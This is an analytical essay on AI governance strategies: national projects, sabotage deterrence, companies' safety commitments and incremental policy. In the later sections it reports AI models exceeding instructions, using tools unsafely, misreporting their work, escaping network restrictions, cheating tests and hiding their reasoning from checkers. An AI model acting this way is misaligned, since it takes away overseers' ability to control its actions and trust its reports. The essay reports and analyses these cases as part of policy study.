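### A national project

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The government might not have to nationalise any companies to run one. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct scarce supplies. The project could therefore take so many chips that nobody else could train a leading model. Lawyers disagree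 about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

There are two good arguments for centralising. A company that pauses for safety may lose to another American company, so merging the laboratories would let the country use its lead over China to work on safety. The government could also protect the models better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights.

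The project would have to keep its lead, protect its models, avoid a war, keep its AI under control, prevent a power grab at home and notice in time if it ought to stop. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, it would also have to turn its lead into an advantage that rivals cannot undo. Failing any one of these seven conditions could be enough to cause a disaster. If the project had a 90% chance of meeting each, and the chances were independent, it would meet all seven only 48% of the time. The real chances are unknown and surely related, since a stolen model, for example, would shrink the lead and make war more likely. But even someone who is fairly optimistic about each condition has reason to worry about the project as a whole.

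The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the danger of a power grab. As Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, a president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, because they are of little use in domestic politics. Superintelligence would be extremely effective there, and a national project would give control of it to the president, who is best placed to abuse it.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should start an AI project, but proposes seven safety features in case one does. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or forbid the training of a new model. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to show that going ahead was safe. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance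 of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The board would also limit AI systems' authority over research. Other staff would prepare for crises with foreign governments and develop ways to verify a future treaty.

Technical staff would probably see a danger first, so much of the proposal concerns how to warn leaders. Teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever effective compute (processing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Possible factors in companies' own policies range from two at OpenAI to six at Google DeepMind. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

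These are sensible features, and a company could adopt several of them. Their weakness is that a government would probably start the project in order to win. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends that such a project assess methods for controlling AI and use the results when deciding what to build, but also that it balance this with "an imperative for speed". The board would be under the most pressure in the cases it was set up to handle. In the RAND exercises described in Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential*, participants who thought that general AI would favour whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal processes. A safety board is one of those processes, so a real cabinet might bypass it too, although a few exercises can't predict how a cabinet would behave.

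### Spending a one-year lead on safety

A government whose AI project is a year ahead of its rival's could stop making its AI more capable and put everyone on the project to work on safety until the rival catches up. This may gain less than 12 months, because the lead is a measure of how much work the rival has left, and the rival may do that work faster or find a way to skip it.

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can roughly double the pace of progress. If the rival reaches that pace after four months, it does the remaining eight months of work in four, so the year shrinks to eight months. Theft can shorten the time further. If spies copy the project's best model after three months, and the rival needs two more months to run it and build on it, the government gets five months in all. If the stolen model also doubles the rival's pace, the government gets four.

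A cautious government would stop the safety work and resume the race before its lead had gone. The last column of the table assumes that it does so when the rival still needs three months of ordinary work to catch up.

| What the rival does | Months for safety until it draws level | Months for safety with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at its ordinary pace | 12 | 9 |
| Slows to half its pace because it has less to copy | 24 | 18 |
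| Doubles its pace after 4 months | 8 | 6.5 |
| Steals the model after 3 months and needs 2 more | 5 | 3 |
| Steals the model, which also doubles its pace | 4 | 3 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a national project depends heavily on security. In this example, the government also knows what the rival is doing. If nobody noticed the theft, the government would believe after three months that it had nine months left, when it had only one or two.

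In some respects the example is too pessimistic. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a rival with far fewer chips might be unable to compete even with the same model. The row in which the rival slows down reflects Kokotajlo's view that China mostly follows the United States. That row assumes the project actually stops and keeps its methods secret, so that the rival has no new progress to copy.

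Even the full 12 months might be too little if Kokotajlo is right about how long alignment will take. Gwern, in *winning arms races*, asks advocates of a race what they would do after winning it by a year or two, since other countries would then know that the technology works and would hurry to build or steal their own. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for this from the start and to find a non-violent way of using its advantage that respects other countries' sovereignty and provokes no retaliation. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this may prove impossible, and says the project should then turn to diplomacy. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in "The Manhattan Trap", a game-theory paper summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They conclude that the race is self-defeating because it raises the risks of war, losing control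 of AI and undermining democracy.

### Fighting China to lengthen the lead

A government whose lead is running out could try to slow its rival down. According to SmarterX, the president does this with a US-led coalition in *AI 2040*'s Plan B. In the example above, halving the rival's pace from the start would extend the 12 months to 24.

But China could sabotage American projects in return. In the scenario, the president has to choose in 2031 between handing control to the AIs and going to war. The scenario's advice would be to do neither and look for a better plan.

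### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of sabotage for a different purpose, to keep any country from winning the race to superintelligence. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It argues, as does *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), that a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on its promise to be peaceful, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI. They would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, covertly at first and by open attack if that failed. A government that expected this would have little reason to start.

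Delaney divides the argument into three premises and puts a probability on each. Each later premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70%).
2. China then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

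Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works this way. The result would be 15% if each guess were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher. Delaney makes China the deterring country for simplicity, but the logic applies to any pair of rivals.

Deterrence requires rivals to be able to see and damage each other's projects, and to share an understanding of what would provoke an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that the deterring country must be willing to carry out its threat. It notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, so destroying data centres in peacetime would be a dramatic step.

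### Seeing the danger in time

A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, as Wildeford observes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but AI research has no equally obvious trigger. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design the next generation by themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. MIRI also expects AI to approach that line gradually, doing slightly more of the research each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack.

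Events since then support this objection. AI already causes most of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. A foreign government would struggle to tell which month's increase had passed the threshold, and would lack METR's access. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's designers acknowledge.

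Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Inspections could later allow more precise lines. MIRI finds this circular, because rivals are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to act if a line is crossed, but they need inspections to know whether it has been crossed. Ambiguous threats work better against acts whose damage everybody can see, such as a cyberattack that causes a blackout, than against a laboratory's use of AI for research, which is not visible.

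### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Sabotage may only delay a determined government. Developers can resume from a saved copy of their work, and an attack is unlikely to reach all the chips. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If a government expects to gain world domination, it may accept a delay, and the country trying to deter it would have to threaten something worse than sabotage.

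Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping everyone. They argue that a government that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is plausible, and a delay is worth having for someone whose main concern is alignment. But it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no country would dare to start.

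### Escalation

Mazarr, a RAND researcher, fears what he and two colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a mistaken report. MAIM relies on striking first, whereas nuclear peace, he adds, depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither gained by striking first.

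Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They argue that governments that would attack anyway should agree on responses that escalate from minor ones, so that each side has a chance to back down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise finds that both a race and deterrence raise the risk of escalation.

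How convincing this argument is depends on what governments would do if nobody proposed MAIM. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small, uneven steps, and sees no sign so far that American or Chinese officials expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he's right, the policy would lead them to prepare for a war they weren't planning. But if officials come to expect an intelligence explosion, they may consider sabotage without any encouragement, and an escalation ladder would reduce the danger. Since Mazarr wrote, the AI industry has moved closer to automated research, which makes such fears more likely.

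The two views lead to opposite advice on security. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse and protect its AI infrastructure so that an attack could not succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like a bid for dominance. Their proposal conflicts with a national project, which needs the strongest possible protection against theft to keep its lead. Keeping laboratories open enough for deterrence might let spies steal the model, but sealing them off would give rivals a reason to attack early.

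Deterrence is also likely to be temporary, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years while governments develop inspections and move to a more stable arrangement. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a leading model. Rivals could see a chip factory or a giant data centre long before it produced anything dangerous. But the threat would then prevent advanced AI altogether, so people would wait longer for its benefits.

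## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

Halts, slowdowns and national projects all need a government to act, but AI companies can restrain themselves voluntarily. Since 2023, the leading developers have made a series of public promises about dangerous models. The value of these promises depends on whether companies keep them when doing so costs money or lets a rival get ahead.

### What the companies have promised

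In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed to test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's risks to society and build AI that helps with problems such as disease. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments did not specify a level of ability at which a company would have to stop.

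Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks and to plan what it would do if a model exceeded them, according to The Next Web (2024). Each could choose its own thresholds. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate, as Total Telecom reported. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

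The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, four civil society groups and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary did attend the meeting that produced the declaration.

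| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai (China) | No | Yes | No |

In Paris, the developers promised to publish the known risks of their most advanced models, let qualified independent experts test them, build ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that test results would go into a public repository in a standard format, unless they were sensitive. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm.

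The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the text. But he told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

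### From a threshold to a release decision

Companies make their more detailed promises in their own safety policies. Anthropic's handling of the risk of biological weapons is a good example because the company has gone through every step.

The 2026 version of the policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of this kind capable of catastrophic damage.

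Anthropic then tests whether a model has reached the threshold, which has proved harder than the company expected. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because knowing biology is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

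Anthropic introduced the required safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out the danger. They include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model's weights against theft.

The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's experts write a report on the risks, other employees look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, learn of the decision promptly. Anthropic needs their approval of the report only when its case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable. The policy requires an outside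 review only if the model is highly capable and the published report leaves out important information. According to Anthropic, a revision in April 2026 let the trust ask for an outside review and gave it a veto over who conducts one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works in much the same way. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

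In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Two weeks later it said that Astra had reached the threshold and would be released generally, but that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The policy changed the timing and terms of the release. At both companies, though, the people who set the threshold also judge the tests and make the decision.

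### Whether companies keep their word

AI companies' early record of keeping voluntary commitments was poor. Before the Seoul summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

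Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the White House commitments. The researchers' rubric was based on the eight commitments and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

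A company with excellent but secret defences would also score zero on security, so the low scores don't prove that these companies left their weights unprotected. Some secrecy about defences is sensible, but the public and rival companies have little reason to rely on a promise that no outsider can check. The scores also measure the companies as they were in 2025 against promises made in 2023, before most of them had safety policies with thresholds.

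METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The count is based only on the text of the policies, so it could include a company that ignores its own thresholds.

More recent evidence comes mostly from the companies. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe, which is believable. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff wouldn't have to rush. That may have been wise, but a company could not have extended a deadline set by law.

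Anthropic has also finished a safety goal early. In February 2026 it set out to build a system that could find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. Anthropic assessed this result itself. Its policy provides for an outside firm to check about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures have kept people safe.

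### Three tests in 2026

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a commitment. Besides the fear of falling behind, Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model came close to one. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. On this point, Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose.

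The case shows that a company can drop a promise before the situation it was written for arrives. Anthropic wrote that no company had yet had to choose between pausing alone and continuing without adequate safeguards, but that the choice looked likely enough to prepare for. Removing the promise doesn't show that Anthropic would have trained a dangerous model if the promise had stayed in place, or that it will never pause. Anthropic states in a later version of the policy that it remains free to pause, but every company is free to do that, including those that never promised anything.

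OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that voluntary restraint can work. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and no regulator had to intervene to stop it. In tests it was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

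However, a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a model that customers loved but that was dangerous to everyone else. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company kept working on the underlying model. Holding back a release also does not protect against accidents inside the company. Eight days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, another OpenAI model escaped its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

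The third case concerns unreleased models. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relays the two main worries: that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

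Axios had more than two dozen sources, but it did not name the employees, and people who are worried may be more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report what share of the staff agrees, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Some of the report matches what people have said under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that developers had no reliable way to align their systems and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

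The companies' replies point to a gap in many of their promises, which cover only releases and so don't limit how companies use models internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August, Anthropic had disclosed that it was using a system called "Model 2" heavily for coding and for producing data, and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Some other commitments apply before release. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies during development, and Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significant new ones.

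### Why rely on promises at all

Speed is the main advantage of voluntary action. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. California's law on the same subject took effect more than two years later, and Congress still hasn't passed one.

Companies also know their own models best and can correct a badly designed rule faster than a legislature could amend a law. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the three months after the February rewrite, once to clarify a threshold that readers had found ambiguous. The same flexibility allowed the company to remove its promise to pause.

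GovAI describes companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators could see that large developers could write down and publish their thresholds, which made it harder for the industry to claim that a legal requirement to do so was impossible to meet. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework that uses parts of its voluntary policy to meet the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

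So far, though, the legal requirements that grew out of these policies mostly concern transparency. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would also produce agreement on when everyone should take stronger measures, but it admits that this mostly hasn't happened. In a list of complaints included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's critic Nathan Calvin says that the framework it wrote to comply with the law is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding on how it uses models internally. If Calvin is right, the promises that a state can enforce don't cover internal use, which is where an intelligence explosion would start.

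The last argument is that restraint by a few companies matters a great deal as long as only a few can build the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The words "or required" are important because a company may be willing only if its rivals are too.

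### Two companies that would both rather slow down

Competition can defeat voluntary restraint even when every company wants restraint to succeed. In a hypothetical example, two companies each choose whether to race or show restraint in developing their next generation of models. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion from that generation. If only one races, it takes $6 billion of the other's business. Each company that races also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $40 billion, which is an expected cost of $4 billion each.

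| One company's result, in $ billions | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains itself | 10 | 10 − 6 − 4 = 0 |
| Company races | 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 |

Both companies would rather hold back together, which gives each $10 billion, than race, which gives each $2 billion. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing raises its result from $10 billion to $12 billion if the rival holds back and from $0 to $2 billion if the rival races. In both cases, the company gains $6 billion of business and bears only $4 billion of the added risk, while the other $4 billion falls on its rival. The table doesn't include the harm to everyone else.

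A company's beliefs about the danger can change whether it races. If one of the two expected the disaster to cost it $70 billion, racing would add $7 billion to its expected losses but gain it only $6 billion, so it would hold back even if its rival raced. The less worried company would then take the lead. Marks described something similar when he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors.

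After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns. The dispute was about military use, not the pace of research, but it shows how quickly a competitor can take business that another company refuses.

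#### Repeated dealings

The companies will probably face the same choice again when they develop the next generation of models, which gives them a reason to cooperate. If each holds back until the other races, and both race in every generation after that, a company that breaks the arrangement gains $2 billion once and then loses $8 billion in each later generation. Restraint is the better choice if, after each generation, there is at least a 20% chance of another one on the same terms.

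Companies in an ordinary industry can easily meet that condition. But a company that expects to reach superintelligence may think this round is the last, since the winner would be too far ahead for others to punish. It may also expect to gain much more from winning. If racing alone brought in an extra $30 billion instead of $6 billion, the chance of another round would have to be at least 76% for restraint to pay. Voluntary restraint therefore becomes less stable as superintelligence gets closer.

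#### Disclosure

A company can respond to a rival's racing only after noticing it. If that takes three generations of models, the rival collects the extra profit three times before the arrangement collapses. In the original example, the chance of a further round would then have to be at least 58%, instead of 20%, for the arrangement to hold. Quick, reliable disclosure makes cheating less attractive without any new law. The public repository planned in Paris could help if companies report promptly and someone checks what they submit.

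In its present policy, Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, it will match their standard and delay its own models until it does. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 59% of the time. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition holds.

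#### A legal penalty

A fine can make restraint the better choice for both companies, even if neither trusts the other or expects another round. In the original example, a company gains $2 billion by racing, whatever its rival does, so the expected fine would have to exceed that amount. If regulators caught only one offender in four, the fine itself would have to exceed $8 billion.

The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Over a six-month generation of models, the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be about $180 million, less than a tenth of the gain in the example. If the prize were $30 billion, the expected fine would have to exceed $26 billion to deter a company, and a government might do better to stop the training than to fine the company for it. The example's figures are invented, but a penalty that would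 be severe for an ordinary company may be trivial compared with what an AI company's leaders expect from superintelligence.

### What a careful leader could do with a few months

A company that is well ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. Greenblatt's Plan C relies on a leading company using a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment.

The leading company would probably start with security, because it would lose its lead if someone stole its model. It could then examine its strongest model for hidden aims before using it to build the next one, and reject training methods that made the model's reasoning harder to read. The model could do much of the safety research under close supervision. The company could also publish its safety methods so that its rivals could use them when they reached the same point.

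A short lead can allow more safety research than its length suggests. Suppose a company normally uses 5% of its research compute for safety and raises this to 80% for six months. It would use as much compute for safety in those six months as in eight years at the old rate. It would produce fewer ideas than in eight years of normal work, however, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before designing the next, and many of the people moved to safety would be new to the subject.

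Anthropic took a small step of this kind in November 2026, when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

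These numbers are why most authors treat Plan C as a fallback. Kokotajlo thinks that alignment will probably take more than a year, and few companies are likely to have that much time. The leader also has to know that it is leading, although its rivals' best models may be secret. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes its lead is significant. With rivals a few months behind, those conditions may seldom be met. Nothing the company does binds its rivals, so when its lead runs out, it either resumes the race or lets someone less careful take over.

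The plan also gives careful companies a reason to race beforehand, because only the company in front has a lead to use. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will work hard to stay in front, its rivals will speed up in response, and the lead may be shorter when the time comes to use it.

Greenblatt's Plan D is the fallback if the leading company isn't willing to slow down. Under this plan, a small team of employees does what it can with limited compute. The team might persuade its managers to monitor the company's AI systems more closely or to keep a training method that leaves the systems' reasoning readable, because these measures require few resources.

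## Responding as problems arise, and agreeing triggers in advance

Most governments have no plan for superintelligence. They deal with AI problems as they come up, and some experts think this should continue. Others agree, but also want to see it decided now which events should make everyone change course.

### The case against a comprehensive plan

In 1959, the political scientist Charles Lindblom described two ways of making policy. Officials who follow the "root" method settle their goals first and then look for the means to reach them, taking every important factor into account and relying heavily on theory. Officials who follow the "branch" method, which Lindblom called muddling through, compare a few options that differ slightly from what they do already. According to the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, they leave out important outcomes, alternatives and values, and learn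 from successive comparisons instead of from theory. They don't have to agree on a goal, because a policy is good enough if people with different goals can accept it.

Plan A resembles the root method because it depends on theories about systems nobody has built and requires the United States and China to agree on far more than the next step.

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objects to Plan A on similar grounds. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says that governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, while a step-by-step guide to something as broad as AI and the economy ends up like the worst central planning. He compares the plan's stack of disputed assumptions to "a highly leveraged bet". He also worries that a government able to tap data-centre networks and shut down 90% of training compute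 would have new means of repression, and he argues that the horrors of the past came more often from states than from commerce. He would rely on the trial and error that societies have always used, except for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, that call for precaution.

Nobody would use trial and error on an engineered pathogen, because the first error might kill millions of people and keep spreading. If a misaligned superintelligence is more like a pathogen than a faulty car, it belongs among Krier's exceptions. Krier doubts that it is. He thinks superintelligence need not be a single entity with drives of its own, and he doesn't expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap. He therefore disagrees with Plan A at least as much about what AI will be like as about how governments should make policy.

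The authors reply that Plan A gives people ten years to muddle through, while the other plans give them a few months at most to test alignment methods before handing over to AI. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's deal, one author also conceded that countries would still have to handle most matters case by case. More time does allow more trials, but a reader commenting on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* pointed out that requiring research to be published is a very large change to make at the start, and that someone could fairly say it fixes too much in advance.

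The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that pausing AI in 2023 would have helped anyone work out how to make Claude Mythos safe. Mythos is an Anthropic model whose release brought a marked jump in hacking ability. Tabarrok argues that safety research needs the systems it studies, and that companies will work on safety anyway because customers want AI they can control. This counts against MIRI's halt, which would stop well below expert-level AI, but less against Plan A, which doesn't stop until AIs match the best human experts.

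#### A playbook instead of a plan

An alternative to a fixed plan is a playbook, a set of measures that each help without the others, such as alignment research, outside monitoring, better security and having at least one careful company among the leading AI developers. People try several at once and do more of whatever works. Partial success with one measure still helps a little, and nobody has to wait for a treaty to begin.

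A playbook can be more likely to succeed than a plan. If a plan has four necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has a 41% chance of success. If a playbook has four measures, each with only a 20% chance of being enough by itself, there is a 59% chance that at least one is enough. Both figures assume that the chances are independent.

The second calculation also assumes that one success can be enough, which is the point in dispute. Perfect security at one company would not fix a misaligned model at another. If alignment, security and restraint by rivals are all necessary, nobody under a playbook is in charge of making sure that all three happen.

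### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI affects society. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. The three researchers would ask how to make the trials faster while keeping them safe. Many people don't ask this, either because they think superintelligence will remove such obstacles or because they welcome the obstacles.

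They apply the same thinking to risk. They favour a portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they call resilience the most neglected part. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. RAND contrasts it with the present wait-and-see approach to AI, which it says has failed to strengthen institutions. Resilience is therefore a kind of preparation that doesn't require predicting which shock will come.

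Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has listed what this could involve, including mathematical proofs that software does what it should, secure hardware, pandemic defences and secure food supplies. He doesn't know whether superintelligence is coming soon, and thinks this work is worth doing either way. Mowshowitz agrees that it is worth doing but thinks it would not be enough against superintelligence.

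An essay on the same website as Kapoor and his co-authors' article, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues for resilience over restrictions. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The essay's authors see no equivalent for AI, and think rival states can match the best models within months. They therefore expect restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and would use that time to build defences.

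They also offer a test for measures that go further. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. A global halt has the first two but could avoid the third if legislatures ratified it.

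The essay's claim about physical bottlenecks is too strong for the most capable models, which still need huge data centres to train. The claim is more convincing for abilities already present in models anyone can download, because inspecting data centres cannot undo their release.

### What has to be true for trial and error to work

Muddling through works if people notice errors in time, can undo them, and can respond before the harm spreads.

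Some errors are easier to notice than others. Hugging Face detected the OpenAI model that broke into its systems, and OpenAI could then act. But a model that behaved well until it no longer had to would give no such warning, and trial and error would wrongly make people more confident in it with each uneventful release. Rather than simply assume that warnings will come, Kapoor and his co-authors plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, which would give early notice of a speed-up in AI progress.

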